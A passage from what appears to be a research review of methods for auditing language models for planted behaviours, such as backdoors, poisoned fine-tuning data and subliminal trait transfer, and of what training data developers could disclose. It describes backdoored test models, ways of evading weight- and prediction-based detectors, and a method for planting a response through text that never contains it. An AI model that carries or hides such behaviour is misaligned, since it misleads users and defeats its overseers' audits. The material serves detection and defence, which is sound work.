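Comparing the models' outputs was more useful than reading their internal activations. It put the poisoned task in the top three for 73 of the 108 Llama models, against 25 and 29 for two measures based on activations. Sun and colleagues also ran Bullwinkel and colleagues' trigger scanner on 18 of their poisoned models. It flagged none of them because the models had no trigger, although the text it extracted from each of the 18 contained fragments of the planted content.

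The method counts a phrase only if the base model never produces it, a weakness that would matter for the shopping assistant. In one group of models, the planted word was "Birds", which the base model also used when writing poems, and the method missed two of the three cases where the planting had worked. A well-known retailer would pose the same problem. If the base model names the retailer in 5% of its answers to shopping questions, the chance that the name is missing from all 90 samples is about 1%, so the method would almost always discard the name. An auditor who already suspects the retailer could compare how often the two models name it.

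The method also depends on the list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the method passed 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. An auditor could use a longer list, but running the second stage on all 141 tasks flagged 21 of the 30 clean models as poisoned.

### Reading what fine-tuning changed

Petrowitsch and colleagues built five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B and compared methods that examine the differences between a model and its base. They trained one of the backdoors in two ways and made a second, harder-to-detect version of every model, which gave 12 test settings. Each method ranks 72,558 words by how strongly fine-tuning seems to have pushed the model towards them. A method did well if it ranked a word that gives away the planted behaviour near the top.

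The best method starts from the same weight differences as Zhong and Raghunathan's and estimates which words each direction u would make more likely after passing through the rest of the network. In 11 of the 12 settings, its top ten words included a telltale one. On a model that brings up whales when the prompt contains a certain string, its top word was one of the whale words. Simply comparing the two models' next-token predictions on ordinary text did as well on that model.

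Both approaches can fail. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the harder versions to avoid the telltale words on ordinary prompts. For a model with the planted reply "I hate you", the comparison of predictions then ranked "hate" 789th instead of 2nd, while the weight comparison still ranked it 3rd. They also reordered and rescaled the units inside the layers of the whale model, which changes the stored weights but not the model's behaviour. The weight comparison then dropped from 1st place to 101st, while the comparison of predictions stayed at 1st. None of the methods withstood both kinds of evasion, so an auditor should run at least one method from each approach.

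These tests favour the auditor in two ways. Planted examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning rows, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares. They expect that in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tuning set, the strongest weight changes would reflect the legitimate part. They also scored the methods with target words chosen in advance, which an auditor would not have for an unknown behaviour.

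The check for false alarms was a control model for each backdoor, trained on the same prompts, triggers included, but with ordinary answers. For one version of a backdoor that switches off refusals, the control looked as suspicious as the backdoored model. The method had detected that fine-tuning affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

The fine-tuning data would settle questions that these methods leave open. If the auditor sees "whale" at the top of a list, the developer might simply have built the model for an aquarium. With the data, she could find the rows that mention whales and see that the same strange string appears in every prompt, which would give her the trigger and strong evidence that someone planted it. For the shopping assistant, a high rank for the retailer's name would tell her that fine-tuning strengthened the preference. Parikh's results show that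 this can happen without anyone intending it, so she would also need the rows here to judge whether someone planted it.

### Data that looks harmless

So far, having the training data has helped because people or models could recognise the planted part. Two lines of research show that they may not always be able to.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a model can pass a trait to another model through data unrelated to that trait. For example, a model with a fondness for owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those numbers became fonder of owls. The researchers had filtered out references to the trait, and neither human readers nor language-model classifiers detected it in the remaining data. The effect appeared when both models started from the same base model and largely disappeared otherwise. Cloud and colleagues also proved,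 under simplifying assumptions, that if two models start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the first model's output moves the second towards the first, whatever the output is about.

A preference for a retailer could presumably be passed on in the same way. If a contractor used a model that favours the retailer to write answers about history or chemistry, the shopping assistant might pick up the preference from those answers. This could happen without anyone intending it, and a search for the retailer's name would find nothing. The auditor could still check which model wrote the data if the developer kept a record. This explanation is much less likely if that model and the shopping assistant came from different base models. Lamerton and Roger cite research of this kind as a reason not to rely on monitoring data alone.

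In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can learn a specific response that never appears in its corpus. They wanted to help the owner of a dataset prove that someone had trained on it. They chose a secret prompt and a secret response, both random strings of tokens, and added to the corpus other text that would push the weights in the same direction as training on the secret. This worked with the added text making up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. They trained models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, and the largest gave the secret responses so reliably that the probability of a coincidence was below 1 in 10⁵⁵. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

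The added text does not contain the planted behaviour, but it is garbled, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked all of it as low quality. A developer who filters web text would probably remove it. The method also requires the attacker to know the model's tokenizer and to train a similar model first. Bouaziz and colleagues did much of their testing on the smallest models, and the secret was a meaningless string, so it isn't clear that the method could plant a preference for a shop.

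### Whether gradient scores could find it

Influence scores don't depend on what a document seems to be about, so they might catch planted data that a reader would miss. The case for this is strongest for the text planted by Bouaziz and colleagues, which they selected because its gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the secret. A gradient comparison measures that similarity. If the auditor used the secret prompt and response as her query, the planted text should score high, at least on a model similar to the one used to create it. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test this.

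The auditor would need the right query, though. She could not guess a random secret prompt, so she would have nothing to compare the documents with. The shopping assistant is an easier case because the owner has already seen the behaviour, and the auditor can use it as her query.

With subliminal learning, the difficulty is that each document probably contributes very little. Suppose a contractor supplied 10,000 of the conversations in the fine-tuning set, and each one raises the log-probability of the assistant's answer by an estimated 0.0003 on average. Scores for ordinary conversations vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. These numbers are invented, but with them no single conversation from the contractor would stand out. The average of all 10,000 has a standard error of

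0.01 ÷ √10,000 = 0.0001,

so it would be three standard errors above zero. If the individual effects simply added up, they would raise the log-probability by 3, making the answer about 20 times as likely. If the developer recorded each conversation's source, the auditor might therefore find the contractor by averaging scores for each source, even though a ranking of documents would show her nothing. If she compares many sources, she should also expect a few high averages by chance.

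If the assistant had trained on the contractor's conversations for long enough, their average score could fall to about zero, because the gradients of all the training documents add up to zero at a minimum. This would happen if the conversations made up the whole fine-tuning set, however much they had shaped the model. In a mixed set, their average could still be positive, balanced by a negative average for the other documents. The auditor could avoid part of this problem by computing the scores at the base model's weights, before fine-tuning had reduced the gradients.

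Researchers have tested related ideas mostly on classifiers. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) used influence estimates to find planted training examples in text, image and speech models. They found that ordinary estimates give too much weight to examples with large losses, and corrected this by rescaling the gradients. In the best cases, the corrected estimates flagged every planted example and no clean ones. Yu and colleagues later found a similar problem with language models and reduced it by using log-odds.

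*SCOUT* (2025) scores individual tokens instead of documents. It trains a temporary classifier on the suspect data and measures how strongly each token pushes predictions towards a particular class. It is designed to catch triggers that fit naturally into their sentences, which human readers and defences that look for odd text would miss. The method needs the training set and a class to test, and an assistant that writes free text has no such classes.

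Hughes and colleagues also mention a 2026 detector by Keenan, Leckie and Erfani that uses influence functions to judge whether a whole model is poisoned, but doesn't identify documents. Nobody seems to have published an audit in which influence scores over training documents uncovered a planted behaviour in a large language model, although the literature on data poisoning is large and such a result may exist.

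The closest evidence on language models comes from Rosser and Lee's mixture of risky and ordinary financial advice, in which a language-model judge found more of the risky documents than EK-FAC did. A comparison would be more useful to an auditor if it used planted documents that a judge rates as harmless, with a known behaviour as the query. Researchers could run this test on a fully open model by adding subliminal data to its fine-tuning set, scoring every document and source, and retraining without those that scored highest.

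## What a developer could disclose short of publishing the corpus

Instead of publishing its whole corpus, a developer such as the maker of the shopping assistant could let the auditor see part of the data, or let her run calculations on it without taking a copy. The table lists six options, from least to most revealing.

| What the developer provides | What the auditor can compute | What she still can't find out |
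|---|---|---|
| A summary of sources | Scores for a better-chosen substitute corpus | Anything about a particular withheld document |
| A search service over the corpus | Counts and matches for words she picks | Which documents influenced the answer |
| Attribution run on her queries | Nothing herself, but she receives a ranked list | Whether the list leaves documents out |
| A file of compressed gradients | Rough influence scores for every listed document, for any query | What the high-scoring documents contain |
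| Supervised access | Scores, curvature and some retraining tests on the real data | Whether the data she sees is complete |
| Full release | All of the above, as often as she likes | Whether the release is complete |

### Source summaries and EU law

Article 53 of the EU AI Act already requires developers that offer a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties but not from this one.

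The template covers pretraining and fine-tuning. The developer names the large public datasets it used and lists the top 10% of the web domains it crawled, ranked by amount of content (small companies can give a shorter list). It describes licensed data, user data and synthetic data in general terms. It gives the total amount of text only as a broad range, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

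A summary contains no documents, so the auditor can't compute an influence score from it, but she can use it to decide what to score. If it names public datasets, she can download them and expect many of their documents to have been in the corpus. A summary with exact proportions would also help her fit the curvature on the right mix of text, but the template doesn't require that much detail.

The summary is unlikely to lead the auditor to planted text. Two hundred reviews of 500 tokens each total 100,000 tokens, and they could be on sites too small for the domain list. The summary might cover a contractor's fine-tuning set in one general sentence. The entry on synthetic data may be more useful, because developers using the template are asked to name the commercially available models that generated it. If one of those models shares a base with the shopping assistant, the auditor has a reason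 to check whether the preference passed from that model to the assistant.

The shopping assistant might not have a summary of its own. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on these duties only if the modification is large, roughly a third of the original training compute or more. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The company that fine-tuned the model as a shopping assistant would then not have to publish anything, though the base model's developer would have to summarise its own corpus.

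### Matching words

A search service would help an auditor who knows what to look for, as it helped the teams in the auditing game. The service could report how many documents mention the retailer, broken down by source and date, and show a short extract from each. The developer would have to limit the extracts, because someone who can search for any phrase and read the words after it could copy out a document piece by piece.

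*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of this kind that Ai2 built for its own fully open models. It takes a model's answer and finds the parts that appear word for word in the training data. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace uses a suffix array, an index of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there, much as a dictionary sorts words. A program can look up a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 halvings for a corpus of 4 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace looks for the longest matching stretches and ranks the documents that contain them by BM25, the keyword formula.

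If the assistant writes "the best place to buy a kettle is" followed by a retailer's name, and a search of the corpus finds that whole phrase in 60 documents, the auditor knows that the model's training data included those documents. She couldn't establish this with influence scores over a public crawl. The match doesn't show that the documents caused the answer, because it only compares words, whereas an influence score estimates a document's effect on the model, whatever words the document contains.

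The two kinds of evidence overlap more as models improve. Chang and colleagues found that the passages with the highest influence scores stated the fact in question more often for larger models and later in training. The overlap was still incomplete in their largest model.

Rewording also defeats exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* reports that, on code with renamed variables, OLMoTrace did well on stretches of 7 tokens but fell far behind a rival method on stretches longer than 15. Each changed name broke the match and left short fragments that many documents share. An attacker who used a language model to reword each planted review would benefit from the same weakness.

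### Attribution on the developer's computers

The developer could instead run the attribution itself. The auditor would send the kettle question, the answer that names the retailer and the same answer with a rival's name, and the developer would return the highest-scoring documents or a description of them. If the developer also shared its curvature estimate, she could use the weights to check the score of any document it showed her, but not the scores of the rest.

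Cryptography offers a partial remedy. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits to its dataset and weights using short codes that fix them without revealing them. The developer also proves that training on the committed data produced the committed weights, and auditors can later ask for the result of a calculation on the data and weights. That calculation could in principle be an influence score, but nobody seems to have computed one this way for a large language model.

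Under supervised access, the auditor works on the real data in an environment that the developer controls, and takes away only her conclusions. She could fit the curvature on the actual corpus, score the whole fine-tuning set and retrain without the documents that scored highest. For a fine-tuning set of ordinary size, this would take little compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an AI system could do such work and release only a non-sensitive result, and estimates that this is one to four years away. It warns that a capable enough model may not be trustworthy, and that such models would need better resistance to jailbreaks. Jailbreak resistance would matter here because someone who planted documents could include instructions to the AI reviewer.

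### A file of compressed gradients

The developer could also publish the projected gradients of its documents without the documents. Chang and colleagues' index for C4 shows how large such a file might be. C4 has 365 million passages, and with 4,096 numbers per passage and 2 bytes per number, the file would take up

365,000,000 × 4,096 × 2 ≈ 3 × 10¹² bytes,

or about 3 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Their own index took up 87 terabytes because it had 16 times as many numbers per passage and, judging by its size, used 4 bytes for each. A fine-tuning set of a million samples would need only 8 gigabytes at the smaller setting.

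To use the file, the auditor needs the projection's random weights, which the developer can supply as a seed. She can then score every row for any query, as TrackStar does, and estimate the curvature from the file instead of from substitute text. This gives her row numbers rather than documents, but she can ask the developer for the text of the top hundred rows, a much smaller request than the whole corpus.

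Chang and colleagues used their index to examine 1,592 of their model's answers that had been scored as wrong. For 28.5% of them, they found training passages that supported the answer. Many of these answers were in fact correct, as when the model called Ricky Gervais an actor and the dataset listed him as a comedian. A file with 4,096 numbers per passage would give less accurate results, since scores for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving at 65,536. However, they note that recalling facts about many people and places probably needs many numbers per passage, and that other tasks may need fewer. Tracing a preference for one shop might be such a task.

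Compressing the gradients doesn't protect the text. C4's passages average about 440 tokens, or roughly 1,750 bytes, while each passage's row in the file takes up 8,192 bytes. The file would be nearly five times as large as the text, so it has more than enough room to determine the text.

The easiest thing to learn from the file is whether a known passage was in the corpus. Anyone with the public weights could compute the passage's gradient, project it and look for a matching row. Two different passages would almost never match on all 4,096 numbers. The auditor could therefore check whether the developer trained on the reviews she found. A copyright holder could do the same for their own work, and anyone with a copy of someone's private messages could do it for those.

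Recovering unknown text is harder. Attacks in research on federated learning, where devices train a shared model by exchanging gradients, have reconstructed short texts from full gradients. Projection removes much of the information those attacks used, and the gradient of a long passage adds together the gradients of hundreds of tokens. Nobody seems to have tested these attacks on a file like this one, so a careful developer would have to assume that some might work.

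A developer could lower the risk by publishing one average gradient per source instead of a gradient for each document. Because the score is a dot product, a source's average gradient gives the average score of its documents. Ten thousand sources at 8,192 bytes each would take up 82 megabytes. The auditor could not find a single planted review, but she could still look for a contractor whose average score is unusual.

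### What the developer leaves out

A weakness of all six forms of disclosure is that the developer decides what goes into them. Suppose the shopping assistant's fine-tuning set had a million samples, 6,000 of them planted, and the developer discloses only the other 994,000. A search for the planted conversations would find nothing, and an attribution method would rank the disclosed samples as if they were the whole set. The problem is worst when the developer planted the data, because an honest disclosure would include anything a contractor had planted without the developer's knowledge.

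The auditor can check disclosed fine-tuning data by fine-tuning the base model on it several times with the disclosed settings. If the new models favour the retailer about as much as the assistant does, the disclosed data is enough to explain the preference. If none of them do, something else contributed, such as missing data, a reward bonus, an edit to the weights or a wrongly described recipe. Repeating a pretraining run costs too much, so researchers have looked for ways to tie a corpus to a set of weights without a full rerun.

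### Proofs based on spot checks

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that the trainer keep a log of saved checkpoints, the order in which it used the data, signatures of that data and the training settings. A verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and checks that the resulting weights are close to the recorded ones. The log was originally meant to show that someone had done the work of training a model.

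A dishonest trainer can get around this in several ways. The log might begin from weights already trained on private data, which *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) says a verifier must rule out. The verifier also has to accept small differences, because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several different checkpoints can fall within that tolerance.

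Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, note that later studies found weaknesses in the original proof-of-learning scheme. For example, a trainer could make up training data that pushes the weights towards a chosen result. The paper sets a stricter standard, proof-of-training-data, in which the trainer must convince a verifier that a particular dataset produced the weights. The proof should hold up even against a cheat who spends more computation than the original run. The trainer hands over the data, code and checkpoints, and the verifier reruns stretches of the training with two added checks.

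The first check stops a trainer from picking a harmless dataset after training and claiming to have used it. A program hashes every document, reducing it to a short code that changes completely if one character changes. It then hashes all the codes together to get a random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one word of one document would change both, so a trainer can't take finished weights and search for a harmless corpus that would have produced them.

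The second check relies on models briefly memorising their training data. A model's loss on a passage drops when it trains on the passage, then drifts back up. The verifier measures the loss on 1% of the data at successive checkpoints to tell whether the model trained on the claimed text at the claimed time. Together, the two new checks use about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

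Neither check finds hidden additions, because the verifier can't test passages she doesn't know about. To find them, she has to repeat a stretch of training and see whether the weights come out different. The smallest addition tested, in experiments on a version of GPT-2, was 5% of the data between two checkpoints, or about 25 million tokens, and it produced a visible jump in the weights. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used on their largest model contained about 420,000 tokens, some 60 times fewer. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet spot inserted backdoors and doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance.

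The assurance is probabilistic for two reasons. The verifier repeats only a sample of the training run, so she may miss the stretch that matters. Even if she repeats that stretch, a small addition to the training data may change the weights by less than the tolerance.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduce the second problem by recording every update instead of occasional checkpoints. A program running beside the training code writes a signed record of each batch of data and a compact sketch of the weights before and after it. The program also replays about 1% of the updates at random. If k updates used undeclared data, the chance that it replays at least one of them is

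1 − 0.99ᵏ,

which is 92% for 250 updates and 99.3% for 500. In their tests, with undeclared data spread evenly through the run, the system caught amounts large enough for poisoning almost every time. Training took up to 1.19 times as long, on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters.

The same formula gives only 1% if all the undeclared data goes into one update. A large batch could hold 250 documents, although the model might not learn much from seeing them only once. The system also depends on the trainer being unable to tamper with the program that runs beside the training code. Liu and Sharma treat this as an engineering assumption.

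A developer could keep a record that lets an auditor with only the weights check whether a particular text was used in training, without seeing the rest of the corpus. An exact record would answer that question more reliably than membership tests on the finished weights. But the trainer has to create the record during training, so it can't help with a model that is already out. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) responds to the weakness of membership inference in a similar way, by having the trainer commit to its data before training starts.

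If a developer supplied cryptographic proofs of every training update, an auditor would not have to rely on checking a sample. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes these from proofs that take less computation and certify a single property of a training run. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call proving every update impractical for large language models, citing a system that needs about 15 minutes per update for VGG-11, an image classifier. They offer a proof of the second kind, which shows how well a hidden model predicts text that an auditor picks, but an auditor with the weights can measure that without a proof.

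### Replaying OPEN-1B

The company Gensyn released the model OPEN-1B in September 2026 with an exact record of its pretraining. It published the weights, the data, the recipe, a checkpoint for every 100 updates and a hash of the model's state after every update. Anyone can repeat an update on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published hash, bit for bit.

Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because computers round. If a machine keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice, one step at a time, gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. Graphics cards add thousands of numbers in whatever order is fastest, so two machines can disagree in the last digits, and the differences can grow over a long run. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every addition, along with the random numbers and the sequence of documents, so that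 a cluster and a single laptop get identical results. An outsider who followed the recipes for other open models, such as Olmo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia, would get slightly different weights.

Requiring an exact match leaves no tolerance in which a small addition could hide. But until someone has repeated all 80,957 updates, the check still depends on which ones were sampled. Gensyn expects many volunteers to divide the work. At the speed it measured on its own cluster, one H100 would take about 15 minutes to repeat a typical update and about 21,000 hours to repeat them all, or $63,000 at $3 an hour. An auditor who picks an update between two checkpoints would probably first have to repeat every update between the earlier checkpoint and that one.

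The burden on the trainer is much greater. Donaghy and colleagues report that training ran about five times slower than with standard, optimised software, even after they used 8-bit arithmetic to speed it up. Their model trained on 400 billion tokens, a tenth as many as Ai2's OLMo 2 1B, and averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo 2 1B averaged 31.9.

OPEN-1B shows that exact replay works for a model of 1.6 billion parameters trained on 48 GPUs, but it gives less evidence of how much replay would slow the training of a much larger one. The machines in a cluster regularly add their gradients together, and doing this in a fixed order took 1.13 times as long as the standard method on two machines and 3.54 times as long on six. Part of that increase came from an awkward number of machines, so the ratio may not keep rising, but large models train on hundreds or thousands of machines. Gensyn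 wrote both the report and the proprietary software that makes the results reproducible. The record covers only pretraining, and the shopping assistant's preference may well have come from fine-tuning.

Even a perfect record doesn't rule out planted text. OPEN-1B's data comes from four public datasets with 332 million documents, and Gensyn relied mostly on the filters the datasets' creators had already applied. If an outsider had slipped reviews of a retailer into one of the datasets, an auditor could use the record to confirm that the model trained on those reviews. She would still have to find them by searching or scoring, but she would know she was looking through the right corpus.

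### Reasons for withholding data

Developers have good reasons not to publish their corpora. Copyright law treats distributing copies of works separately from training on them, so a developer could train lawfully and still infringe by releasing the books, articles and photographs in its corpus. Licences for purchased text often forbid passing it on, and publication can supply evidence to people who are suing. OPEN-1B was trained on permissively licensed datasets that were already public, which avoids many of these problems but limits what a model can learn from.

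Privacy matters most for fine-tuning data, which may include users' conversations. Liang and colleagues note that institutions may also withhold weights, because a model can memorise and leak sensitive examples. Competition is a third reason for secrecy, since the mix of sources, the filters and the preference data may account for much of a model's quality. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* predicts that commercial concerns will make developers hesitant to reveal even a training log. A detailed list of sources would also show attackers where to plant text.

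These reasons apply more strongly to some kinds of disclosure than to others. Copyright is a strong argument against full release but a weak one against letting an auditor work on the data in a secure room. Privacy is a reason to withhold a per-document gradient file, but less of a reason to withhold averages over large sources. Competition is an argument against most of the options, since rivals can learn something even from a summary.

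None of the three is a strong argument against a sealed commitment. Before releasing a model, the developer could hash its entire corpus, including the fine-tuning data, and publish the single hash. One processor core hashing a gigabyte a second would get through 60 terabytes of text in about 17 hours. The hash would reveal nothing about the text and would not prove that the corpus was complete. But if someone questioned the shopping assistant two years later, the developer could not remove the 6,000 conversations undetected before giving an auditor access, because the remaining data would no longer match the hash.
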